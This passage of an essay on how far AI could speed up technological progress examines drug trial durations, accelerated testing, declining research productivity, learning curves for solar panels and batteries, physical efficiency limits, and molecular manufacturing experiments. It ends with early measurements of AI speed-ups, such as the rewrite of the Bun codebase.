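Better drugs can shorten the trials too. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* finds that cancer drugs aimed at patients with particular characteristics spent a median of 59 months in clinical development, compared with 94 for other cancer drugs. This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. But selecting patients this way may not have caused the whole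 difference, because companies may have done it for the drugs that already looked strongest.

Regulators can save some time by reviewing drugs faster, but less than two years. The median review by the US Food and Drug Administration fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, so the extra staff probably explain much of the improvement.

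Special programmes can shorten trials by allowing earlier evidence of benefit. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* estimates that accelerated approval saves about three years. But in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, rare-disease drugs with both accelerated approval and other special status took 7.2 years, no less than similar drugs without accelerated approval. Drugs without breakthrough or fast-track status took 8.2 years. The groups were small and differed in other ways, so the true saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to three years.

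If it were three years and the trial phases overlapped as in the table, one drug would take about seven years instead of 16. That is about 2.3 times faster, even with discovery taking no time.

### Waits that have a substitute

A fixed-time step can sometimes be shortened by changing what people measure, even if more thinking doesn't speed up the step itself. In many trials, researchers have to wait for enough infections, heart attacks or deaths to compare the groups. Apart from the time to recruit patients, the wait is roughly

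time = events needed / (number of patients × events per patient per year)

If a trial needs to record 150 heart attacks and 1% of patients have one each year, it will take a year and a half with 10,000 patients but less than four months with 50,000. More money and faster recruitment can therefore eliminate much of this wait.

More patients can also reveal rare side effects sooner. A trial of 30,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. But a one-year trial of any size will miss a side effect that first appears after five years. Regulators can approve the drug and monitor the people who take it, but those patients then bear the risk during those five years. American regulators accepted more risk for HIV drugs and let companies apply for approval before completing large trials. Hanney and colleagues report that these drugs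 had the shortest final trials and overall development times.

Doctors can shorten a trial by using a surrogate measurement, which is something that changes early, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of waiting to see who falls ill. But someone has to run at least one long trial to learn whether the surrogate predicts the outcomes patients care about, so the first treatment of a new kind, such as a drug against ageing, would benefit the least.

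Without such a trial, a surrogate can mislead. In the late 1980s, researchers tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack and found that the drugs increased deaths.

Engineers can often make a product age faster by heating it. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature. A test at 40 °C above normal would then run 16 times faster and reproduce the effects of ten years of storage in less than eight months. The test gives the wrong answer if the heat causes damage that wouldn't occur in normal use, which is a common problem with batteries.

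Metal fatigue depends mainly on how many times a part bends. A part that bends once a second in use reaches 100 million cycles in about three years, but a test machine that bends it twenty times a second gets there in about two months. Rust and the slow stretching of hot metal depend on time as well as cycles, so engineers can't speed up those tests as reliably. In fusion, a more intense neutron source could damage a wall material faster, but researchers would have to build one first.

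A trusted simulation can replace a physical test. It works best when people know the relevant scientific laws and have plenty of measurements to check it against. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy points out that AI weather forecasts became good only after more than fifty years of work on physical simulations and sensor data. He guesses that AI could help with about 30% of what holds up new airliners, which would limit the speed-up to 1.4 times. He gives no data for the 30% figure, which would rise if regulators accepted simulations in place of more of the flight tests.

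**Redesign.** Engineers can also change the product so that a long test matters less. The mirror that collects the light in an EUV source was supposed to last 30,000 hours, which takes more than three years of continuous running to confirm. By 2017 Fomenkov and colleagues had shown that one could survive more than 100 billion pulses, equivalent to about 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. Chipmakers went ahead without waiting for a full-length test because they could replace a worn mirror. A hip implant is much harder to replace, so its makers have more reason to wait for long-term results.

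### What speed-up the histories allow

The histories suggest that prompt funding and much better design could have sped up the development of a new kind of technology by a factor of about two to three and a half, measured from the first result. This assumes that laboratories and factories worked no faster than they did at the time. Better design without prompt funding would have sped things up less, especially for EUV lithography and penicillin.

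The COVID-19 vaccines were developed 11 to 16 times faster than usual because a method was nearly ready, governments were willing to waste money, and the virus infected trial participants quickly. A tenfold speed-up looks possible for other products that meet similar conditions, such as a new vaccine against a common virus. To fit a century of progress into a decade, AI would have to make these conditions common by developing general methods in advance and making experiments cheap. Robots that built laboratories and test equipment could raise the lower estimate considerably, since much of the EUV work consisted of building one machine after another.

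These estimates could be wrong by a wide margin. All four technologies succeeded, and the two fast ones are famous partly because they were fast. It is also much easier to see now than in 1975 that researchers should have tried carbon electrodes.

An experiment could separate the effect of better design from that of more equipment. A funder could give sixty battery teams the same target for energy, cost and lifetime, and randomly divide them into four groups. One group would get the best AI systems, another ten times as much test equipment, another both, and the last neither. If the teams with only AI reached the target ten times sooner than those with neither, thinking would have been a much bigger part of the delay than the four histories suggest. If the AI helped only the teams that also had more equipment, a shortage of test equipment would be the bottleneck.

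For drugs, the more useful test would be for governments to choose half of the promising drugs for common diseases by lottery and give them the support the COVID-19 vaccines had, with public money for overlapping trials and regulators who review results as they arrive. If phases overlapped by half, a drug with average phase durations would take about 7.5 years from the first trial to approval instead of 10.5. If the chosen drugs took only three years and were as safe as the others over the following decade, most of the present delay would be due to money and procedure. If they still took seven, governments would gain more from paying for larger trials and better surrogate measurements than from speeding up the paperwork.

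## Whether each further improvement costs more research

The estimates for batteries, drugs and lithography each covered a single development. Over a longer period, engineers improve the same technology many times, and each round may take more research than the one before. If so, AI would have to supply more and more research to keep up today's pace. The best-known evidence that research requirements are rising comes from Bloom and colleagues, who calculate research productivity by dividing yearly percentage growth by the effective number of researchers.

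The effective number of researchers is the research budget divided by a researcher's pay. If the budget rises from $20 million to $80 million while pay rises from $20,000 to $80,000, the effective number stays at 1,000. The real headcount is lower because part of the budget buys equipment. That equipment usually improves over time, so 1,000 effective researchers today should do more than 1,000 could fifty years ago.

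### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

From 1971 to 2014, the number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing by 35% a year (with continuous compounding). Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell 18-fold. It halved about every ten years, even though density growth did not slow.

The growth equation for ideas gives a rough estimate of progress if the number of researchers had never grown. With no parallel penalty and a β of 0.19, which fits these figures, density would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold. That is ten doublings instead of 21 or 22, and the next doubling would have taken more than eight years. The industry did about six times as much research as a fixed workforce would have done and got about twice as many doublings.

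The results for other fields are similar but less tidy.

| Field | Progress | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Corn and soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yields grew at a roughly steady rate | Up about sixfold, or more than 20-fold counting only breeding and genetic engineering |
| Cotton and wheat | Yields grew at a steady rate | Roughly constant for long periods |
| Medicine | Fewer years of life saved per clinical trial or paper in the long run | Rising |
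| American economy since the 1930s | Productivity growth slowed | Up about 20-fold |

Research productivity can hold steady for decades, as it did for cotton and wheat. In medicine, too, each trial or paper saved at least as many years of life as before during some periods before 1990. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews these results alongside evidence from other researchers. But companies in Germany and China need more research than they used to for the same percentage growth in sales, and this decline in research productivity is steepest in China. In computer vision, research effort grew about tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up.

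### Objections to the measure

Researchers work on many things that these measures don't count. Chip engineers try to save energy as well as pack in transistors, and a crop that resists pests can save a farmer money without raising the yield. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it can explain such large changes. Research on corn yields could be as productive as it used to be only if its share of all corn research had fallen by 83% to 95%. The share of chip research aimed at density would have had to fall from all of it to about a twentieth.

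Some critics object to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. Clancy's review for the OECD gives the example of American corn between 1980 and 2008, when total spending on farm research hardly changed. Yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, but as yields grew, that increase went from a 1.5% gain to a 1% gain. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research became less productive, even though each year's research still added as much corn per acre as before.

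The choice of measure matters even more for chips. In absolute terms, each researcher added about 160,000 times as many transistors to a given area of chip in 2014 as in 1971. The growth equation applies to both measures. When β is 1, a constant research effort adds a constant amount each year, as with corn. For chips, β is well below 1, so a constant effort adds more each year.

Estimates of β for the whole economy range from about 2.4 to 3, high enough that even the absolute gains from the same research effort shrink as productivity rises. At 2.4, those gains fall to about 38% of their earlier size once productivity has doubled. Measuring progress in absolute amounts instead of percentages therefore answers the complaint about corn but doesn't help with the economy as a whole.

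A better objection, from Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel, is that progress comes largely from new kinds of technology, which studies of one technology at a time miss. Breeding faster horses probably did get harder, but people built cars instead. Bloom and colleagues' results for medicine partly address this, because each year of life saved took more research even as doctors moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy and then to gene therapy. Their data on companies and the whole economy also include new products.

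But those broader measures are less reliable. A company can sell more because it entered a new market, and an economy's measured productivity can slow because people spend more on services. The chip data are much cleaner, though they can't show whether a new field will replace an exhausted one.

### Patents per research dollar

The most important recent re-estimate, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), counts patents instead of economic growth. It follows the patents of all American firms over 45 years and finds that firms now get more patents for each unit of research they pay for. The growth left over after accounting for patents has declined.

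According to a 2025 draft cited in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, patents per research dollar had risen by half since 1977 at the average firm, and breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. The first increase was within the margin of error, but an 18-fold fall would have been obvious.

The essay concludes that researchers are as inventive as ever and that markets have become worse at rewarding them. It cites evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. If that is the main problem, AI could invent many better products without raising incomes much until the firms that make them win more customers.

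But patents are a doubtful measure of ideas. A company can divide one invention among several patents, or patent something it would once have kept secret. The 2025 draft also found that the average patent now adds less to a firm's stock market value. That could mean markets reward good ideas less, as the essay argues, or that the ideas are less valuable.

The two sets of results are also more compatible than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues link a firm's productivity growth to growth in its patents. If patents only keep pace with research, a firm that wants 4% more patents every year has to do about 4% more research every year. Bloom and colleagues describe much the same burden. Weak competition can't explain the chip results, because transistor density doesn't depend on which firm has the largest market share.

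The reason for the decline affects how far it would apply to AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) mentions the explanation that people have to learn more before they can contribute, because there is more to know. AI systems would largely avoid repeating that learning, since a company can train one model and run millions of copies. The decline would affect AI much more if the remaining improvements are harder to find, because AI would have to try more designs too.

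### Learning curves

Learning curves use the number of units people have made instead of the amount of research they have done. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour needed to build an aircraft fell as a factory built more of them. In what is now called Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (total units ever made)^(−w)

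Solar panels are the most famous example. In round numbers, they became about 200 times cheaper while installed capacity grew about 100,000-fold. The fall per doubling follows in four steps:

- Capacity doubled log₂(100,000) = 16.6 times.
- The price halved log₂(200) = 7.64 times.
- The exponent w is therefore 7.64 / 16.6 = 0.46.
- After one doubling, the price is 2^(−0.46) = 0.73 of what it was, which is a fall of about 27%.

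The result depends on the starting point, because early capacity was tiny and nobody knows it exactly. If capacity had grown a million-fold, the same total fall in price would mean a 23% drop with each doubling. Published estimates are usually between 20% and 25%.

If production causes the fall in costs, costs can't drop faster than people build factories and use them. If each doubling of capacity cuts the cost of solar panels by 27%, another tenfold drop would take about 150 times today's capacity. Reaching that would take 22 years if capacity doubled every three years, and about seven if it doubled every year, as in Binder's automated economy.

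It would also require buyers for the panels. The world has more than two trillion watts of solar capacity, and 150 times as much would generate over twice the energy people now use from all sources. If research causes the fall in cost, AI could find many of the same savings without anyone making all those panels.

### Why the data fit both explanations

A learning curve can fit the data perfectly even if production experience does nothing to lower the price. If the 200-fold fall in price took 40 years, and price and capacity both changed at steady rates, the price fell by about 12% a year and capacity doubled every 2.4 years. A 12% fall every year and a 27% fall with every doubling of capacity then describe the same price history. Research spending that also grew steadily would fit that history equally well.

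If total production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law makes cost fall as e^(−wgt), also a constant percentage per year. The historical data determine the product wg but can't show whether production or the passing of time caused the fall.

The learning curve and the yearly trend give different forecasts only when the growth rate of capacity changes. If capacity started doubling every year, panels would be 80% cheaper after five years according to the learning curve, but only 48% cheaper according to the yearly trend.

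Lower costs can also increase production. If researchers find a cheaper way to make panels, people buy more of them and total production rises, so the graph shows costs falling as production grows. Wartime orders are better evidence of whether production lowers costs, because governments buy more aircraft to fight a war whether or not aircraft have become cheaper.

### What made solar panels and batteries cheaper

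Another approach is to separate a product's cost into the factors that determine it. A solar panel's cost per watt is its cost per square metre divided by the watts it produces per square metre. A panel that costs $100 per square metre and produces 100 watts per square metre costs $1 per watt. Doubling its efficiency cuts that to 50 cents. Halving the cost per square metre as well cuts it to 25 cents, so each change accounts for one of the two halvings.

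*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) used a much more detailed cost model to explain why solar modules became cheaper between 1980 and 2012. Higher efficiency was the largest technical cause, accounting for almost a quarter of the decline. The paper then attributed the technical changes to research, larger factories or experience gained in routine production. Research by governments and companies was the most important. After 2001, larger factories became nearly as important, while routine experience contributed less.

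Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Trancik studied lithium-ion cells in a similar way in 2021. They attributed more than half of the fall in cost to research, mostly in chemistry and materials, and much of the rest to larger factories.

These studies are better evidence than a learning curve, although assigning causes takes judgement. An engineer who tries a new process on a factory's spare production line is arguably doing research and gaining experience at once. Sales also paid for much of the research. MIT News reports that government policies to expand the market played a critical role in making solar panels cheaper. They did so largely by giving companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories.

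The difference between scale and experience matters for automated industry because a company with enough money and customers can get savings from scale by building a large factory straight away. Savings from experience, however, grow only as the total amount produced grows.

If research produced 60% of the halvings in the price of solar panels, it made them about 24 times cheaper, and scale and experience made them another eight times cheaper. AI research could have made much of the 24-fold fall happen sooner. The eightfold fall would still have needed factories, and so would some of the research, because a process that works in a laboratory often fails on a production line.

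### How long growing effort can outrun diminishing returns

Under the growth equation, a faster pace of progress lasts only while research effort keeps growing, so its duration depends on how long AI research effort can grow.

The table uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, in which effort grows fivefold a year, with λ at 0.75. Effort grows for the number of years in the first column and then stays constant for the rest of the decade. Like their estimate that a century of progress requires at least a 600-fold rise in effort, the calculation leaves out equipment shortages and the time experiments take.

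| Years of fivefold growth | Total rise in effort | Years of progress in the decade | Pace at the end of the decade, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5-fold | 22 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 125-fold | 76 | 3.8 times |
| 5 | About 3,000-fold | 143 | 5.6 times |
| 10 | About 10 million-fold | 279 | 40 times |

Three years of growth in effort would therefore deliver about 75 years of progress. When effort stopped growing, progress would be almost 20 times faster than today. Diminishing returns would then halve that speed in less than two years, but they wouldn't undo the progress already made, and the pace would take about 32 years to fall back to today's.

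The result depends much more on the parallel penalty. With λ at 0.5, three years of growth would produce about 52 years of progress instead of 76. If λ falls as effort grows, because millions of AI researchers run out of separate things to do, the gain would be smaller still.

Diminishing returns alone aren't a good reason to expect a small speed-up. Waiting times and tasks that AI can't do are stronger reasons. The weak point in the case for a century of progress in a decade is that nobody has observed what happens when research effort grows more than a hundredfold in three years.

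Data from one industry could start to fill that gap. Suppose battery companies used AI to increase their research effort 100-fold in a year and then held it constant. If λ is 0.75, the pace of improvement should at first rise about 32-fold. If it rose only threefold, either λ is about 0.24 or the companies lack something other than research effort, such as test equipment. How much the pace slowed in later years would show how quickly returns diminish.

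Fast progress would also make diminishing returns easier to measure. With constant research effort, improvement in chip density would take about 15 years to slow to half its historical rate. If it started at ten times that rate, its pace would halve in a year and a half.

Companies would have to record the computing power and staff time they put into research, along with a physical measure such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Counting papers or patents wouldn't be enough, because AI makes both easier to write. To separate the effects of research and production on costs, companies could license the same new designs to factories with very different output. If costs fell equally fast in all of them, research would be the main cause. If costs fell much faster in the factories with the highest output, production would matter more, and AI research alone would bring costs down more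 slowly than the solar and battery studies suggest.

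## How much improvement known physics still allows

The growth equation for ideas has no ceiling. Applied to solar cells, it implies that enough research could push their efficiency past 100%, which is impossible. Whether engineers can keep improving products without new fundamental physics depends on how far today's products are from their physical limits.

### Working out a limit

To find a physical limit, physicists ask what a device has to do however people build it, then calculate the best performance that known laws allow. The classic example is the heat engine, such as the turbine in a power station. It takes in heat at a high temperature T_h, turns some of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature T_c. Heat Q carries entropy Q/T, and total entropy can't fall, so the engine has to give off at least a share T_c/T_h of the heat it took in. That leaves

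maximum efficiency = 1 − T_c/T_h

with both temperatures in kelvin. Sadi Carnot found in 1824 that the two temperatures set the limit, decades before physicists had the concept of entropy. The hottest gas turbines run at about 1,900 kelvin and give off heat at about 300, so their limit is 84%. The best gas-fired power stations reach about 64%.

Nobody could build a useful engine that reached 84% efficiency. Heat flows without loss only between things at almost the same temperature, and then it flows so slowly that the engine produces hardly any power. A physical limit rules out anything better, but it doesn't show that people can build or afford a device that comes close.

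Many limits also apply to only one design. If engineers found turbine materials that survived hotter gas, Carnot's formula would allow higher efficiency. Fuel cells turn fuel into electricity without burning it first, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

### Computing

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information always releases heat. Ordinary chips erase information constantly. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which has two inputs and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, and the output doesn't show which.

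*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) states that an operation turning n equally likely states into m releases at least kT ln(n/m) of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Erasing one bit turns two states into one, so at room temperature (300 K) it releases at least 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × ln 2, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per 16-bit operation. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits, a rough assumption, the chip uses around 240,000 times Landauer's minimum energy.

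Present transistor technology will probably stop improving long before that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate its ceiling by adding up two costs:

energy per operation = energy per switch × number of switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, because random heat motion would otherwise flip it. Each operation also takes energy to charge the wires between transistors. In the middle of the paper's ranges, an operation on 4-bit numbers uses 300 switches and 300 wires about 50 nanometres long. The switching and the wire charging each take about 5 × 10^−17 joules.

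Allowing for uncertainty in all these numbers, Ho and colleagues expect chips of this kind to become about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The true figure could easily be five times higher or lower, and newer chips have already achieved some of this improvement.

Different hardware could save more energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to convert any computation into one that can also run backwards, so it doesn't have to erase anything along the way. Landauer's minimum then doesn't apply to each step, although *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) notes that clearing the memory afterwards still takes energy. A computer built this way also has to run slowly to save much energy, and nobody yet sells one that competes with ordinary chips.

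### Solar cells and lamps

A solar cell absorbs only photons above a certain energy, which depends on its material. Weaker photons pass through, and stronger ones lose their surplus energy as heat. pv Europe puts the resulting efficiency limit at 33.7% for a cell with one light-absorbing material. The limit for silicon is 29.4%, because its threshold isn't ideal and its electrons lose some energy to one another.

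The best large silicon solar cell has reached 28.1% efficiency, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). A perfect silicon cell would produce only about 5% more electricity from the same area.

Solar cells that stack two materials waste less light, because the upper layer absorbs the higher-energy photons and lets the rest through to the lower one. For silicon under a layer of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, pv Europe reports an efficiency limit of 43% and a record of 35.5%. With unlimited layers, the limit is about 68% in ordinary sunlight, and three-layer cells have reached 39.5%.

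Silicon solar panels could still get much cheaper after their efficiency stops rising, because most of the fall in cost that Kavlak and colleagues studied had other causes.

Lamps are also fairly close to their limit. Lumens measure light according to the eye's sensitivity, and one watt of pure green light gives 683 of them by definition. White light also needs red and blue, which the eye sees less well, so a perfect white lamp would give roughly 350 lumens per watt. Old filament bulbs gave about 15, and the best LED bulbs on sale give about 210, a 14-fold gain. A perfect white lamp would be only about 1.7 times as efficient as those LEDs.

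### Batteries and strong materials

A battery's limit depends on its chemistry:

energy per kilogram = charge stored × voltage / mass of the reacting materials

In many electric car batteries, one electrode is graphite, which can store 372 milliampere-hours per gram, and the other is a nickel-rich oxide, which can store about 275. Together they can store about 158 per gram of the two materials combined, which at 3.7 volts gives 585 watt-hours per kilogram. Good cells reach about 300, partly because the casing, metal foils and electrolyte add weight, and partly because removing all the lithium would damage the oxide.

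Battery cells with silicon or lithium metal anodes instead of graphite have reached about 500 watt-hours per kilogram. A reaction between lithium and oxygen would give up to 3,500, but the lithium–oxygen cells built so far wear out too quickly to be useful.

Strength has more room to improve. Pulling apart a perfect crystal takes a stress of roughly a tenth of its stiffness. Graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, has a stiffness of about 1,000 gigapascals and a measured strength of about 130 gigapascals. The strongest carbon fibres on sale have a strength of about 8 gigapascals.

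Flaws explain most of the difference, because stress concentrates at the tip of a crack. A brittle material's strength is inversely proportional to the square root of the length of its longest crack, so making the cracks 100 times shorter makes it ten times stronger. Larger objects are more likely to contain a bad flaw. Stiffness depends much less on a few flaws, and the stiffest carbon fibres are already more than 90% as stiff as graphene.

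### How the room differs

| Device and measure | Best so far | Limit | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar cell, share of sunlight converted | 28.1% | 29.4% | 1.05 times |
| Perovskite–silicon solar cell | 35.5% | 43% | 1.2 times |
| Solar cell with any number of layers, ordinary sunlight | 39.5% | About 68% | 1.7 times |
| Gas-fired power station, share of heat converted | About 64% | 84% at today's temperatures | 1.3 times |
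| White LED bulb, lumens per watt | About 210 | About 350 | 1.7 times |
| Graphite and nickel-oxide battery, watt-hours per kilogram | About 300 | About 585 | 2 times |
| Lightest lithium battery, watt-hours per kilogram | About 500 | About 3,500, using oxygen | 7 times |
| Carbon fibre, strength in gigapascals | About 8 | About 130, for graphene | 16 times |
| AI chip with present transistors, joules per 16-bit operation | 7 × 10^−13 (H100) | 3.4 × 10^−15 | About 200 times |
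| AI chip of any kind that erases 1,000 bits per operation | 7 × 10^−13 (H100) | 3 × 10^−18 | About 240,000 times |

A device that already puts half its energy to use can at most double its efficiency, so power stations and lamps have little room to improve. Computer chips have much more room because they use vastly more energy than their computations require.

Physical limits weaken the claim that engineering gains would last, at least for efficiency in mature devices. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress would make the economy about 3.5 times as productive, but no lamp or gas turbine could become 3.5 times as efficient. Lamps and turbines could still become much cheaper or last much longer, and different products could replace them. For many products, such as cancer drugs, nobody can calculate a limit. The best evidence that medicine and manufacturing can still improve is what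 living things already do.

### Living things as proof

The bacterium *E. coli* copies itself in about 20 minutes in a warm, rich broth, so the laws of nature allow a chemical factory to copy itself within an hour.

Cells can also use energy very efficiently. A ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, adds about 20 amino acids a second, choosing each from 20 kinds. By Landauer's rule, each choice requires at least kT ln 20 of energy, or about 1.3 × 10^−20 joules. The cell uses about 3.3 × 10^−19 joules, only 25 times as much. But the ribosome is far slower than the H100, whose clock ticks nearly two billion times a second, so it doesn't show that fast computing could be equally efficient.

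Some bacteria make ammonia from the nitrogen in air at ordinary temperatures, while fertiliser factories need more than 400 °C and over 100 times atmospheric pressure. The bacteria still need a lot of energy, using at least 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, for each molecule of nitrogen.

Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so known physics allows a large mammal to repair itself for far longer than people do. This partly answers Horgan's doubt that researchers could ever stop ageing, though the whales do still age.

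Known physics allows at least what living things do, and in some cases much more. Crops, for example, typically store around 1% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, far less than a solar panel converts.

Engineers can have a working example of something without knowing how to design one. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, largely by finding out which genes it could survive without. They didn't know what 149 of those genes did, even though the cell couldn't live or grow well without them. Even a complete explanation of a bacterium wouldn't tell an engineer how to design one that builds turbines.

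### Drexler's molecular manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the most ambitious claim about what known physics allows. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he argued that factories could build large products with atomic precision. Their smallest machines would hold reactive molecules and press them onto precise spots, a method he calls mechanosynthesis. Larger machines would then assemble the resulting parts. Zyvex Labs, a company that has pursued this goal, cites living things as proof that molecular machines can work.

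Drexler expects such factories to be extremely productive because their machinery would be so small. A mechanical arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, completes a million times as many movements per second. A machine made of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms per second would place as many as it contains in about 17 minutes. Davidson and Hadshar's last stage of industrial growth, in which the number of machines doubles in days or weeks, depends on technology like this.

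Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that robots able to build things atom by atom were impossible. The summary of his 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots," says they will "never" arrive. He argued that such a robot would need too many "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, and that atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released.

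*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), a chemistry magazine article, introduces letters in which the two men continued the argument. Drexler replied that his machines needed no such fingers because, like enzymes, they would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together.

Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that biology can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. He said machines would bring the right molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. Smalley insisted that pushing molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction, so very few reactions would work reliably.

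Smalley was wrong about water, since chemists had already found enzymes that work in almost dry solvents. His "fingers" argument also did not apply to what Drexler was proposing. But the short list was a serious objection, and Drexler answered it with calculations instead of experiments.

The US National Research Council considered the question in its 2006 report *A Matter of Size*. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, the council found the reliability of such systems very hard to predict and called for experiments.

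### The first experiments

A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has now done some of those experiments. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how its researchers attach carbon to silicon:

- They stand specially designed molecules on a surface to act as tools, each carrying two carbon atoms under an iodine cap.
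- They remove two hydrogen atoms from a silicon chip to create a reactive spot.
- They knock the cap off one tool, line it up with the spot and set the voltage to zero.
- They move the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
- They pull the surfaces apart, and the carbon breaks away from the tool.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms, and the longest chain had four. Making two four-atom chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so all four would succeed in about 70% of attempts. At 93% per step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

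A factory would therefore need to correct its errors. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* reports a first example from the company's work, in which researchers noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it. It also reports that one tool removed the intended silicon atom in all 163 trials and another removed a hydrogen atom in 27 of 28. Biostasis has an interest in the results because it promotes cryonics, and some supporters hope molecular machines will one day revive frozen patients.

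The experiments show that a tool can release the atoms it carries, which is good evidence against Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. They also show why calculation alone might not be enough. In calculations on simpler molecules, the carbon's bonds to the tool and to the silicon were almost equally strong, but in the experiments the bond to the tool nearly always broke first.

Smalley's list is still short, however. The tools can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add pairs of carbon atoms, in a vacuum at −196 °C or colder. Each tool works once, and then the researchers have to switch to another. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) noted that the carbon results hadn't yet been peer-reviewed. Two of the researchers' co-authors, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, have worked on the theory of molecular manufacturing for decades.

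AI can already run part of such work. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained a system to push carbon monoxide molecules into place (*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, 2025). Techno-Science's *This AI builds a material, molecule by molecule* reports that the system arranged 37 molecules in about 900 operations over more than 25 hours. It moved whole molecules and didn't bond them together.

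Each move took about a minute. If one microscope added two carbon atoms a minute, it would need more than three million times the age of the universe to assemble a single gram. Useful production would require enormous numbers of much faster tools, and people would need a way to manufacture them. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to design such a factory, says the first comprehensive plan for developing one came out in 2025, 33 years after *Nanosystems*. Known physics allows some mechanosynthesis, but nobody has shown that it allows a general-purpose factory that copies itself.

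### Limits at ten times the speed

Faster progress would use up the available improvements sooner. The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, starting from the H100, chips would reach Ho and colleagues' ceiling of a 207-fold efficiency gain after 7.7 doublings, or about 21 years. At ten times that rate, they would reach it in about two years, and engineers would then need a different kind of hardware to improve efficiency further.

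That ceiling would also limit how far cheaper computing could expand AI research effort. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free and 207 times as energy-efficient, the same computing would still take about $15 of electricity. Without cheaper electricity or different hardware, computing could therefore become at most about 2,200 times cheaper. Much of the ten-million-fold growth in AI research effort in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case would have to come from better software or from spending far more on computing.

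Strong materials would take longer to reach their limits. Carbon fibres have roughly doubled in strength in the past fifty years, and reaching graphene's strength would take four more doublings. That would take about 200 years at the past pace, or 20 years at ten times that pace, if anyone could make long fibres with few enough flaws.

If progress ran ten times faster, many mature devices would therefore stop gaining much efficiency within a few years. Engineers could keep making them cheaper and more durable, and could improve materials for perhaps two decades. Living things show that much is left to achieve in medicine and self-copying machinery, probably enough for several decades even at that speed. Research costs would rise as each product neared its limit, so later gains could take much longer than these estimates.

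## What AI has sped up so far

In 2025 and 2026 AI systems wrote software, proved theorems, designed drugs and chose laboratory experiments, which provided some measurements to compare with the estimates from history and economics. Speed-ups are largest in work that a computer can check within minutes, smaller where people have to review the result, and smaller still where someone has to make a material or treat a patient. Many of the figures come from companies that sell AI, and most of the figures measure intermediate results, such as lines of code.

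### A program rewritten in eleven days

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That is an untested guess, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

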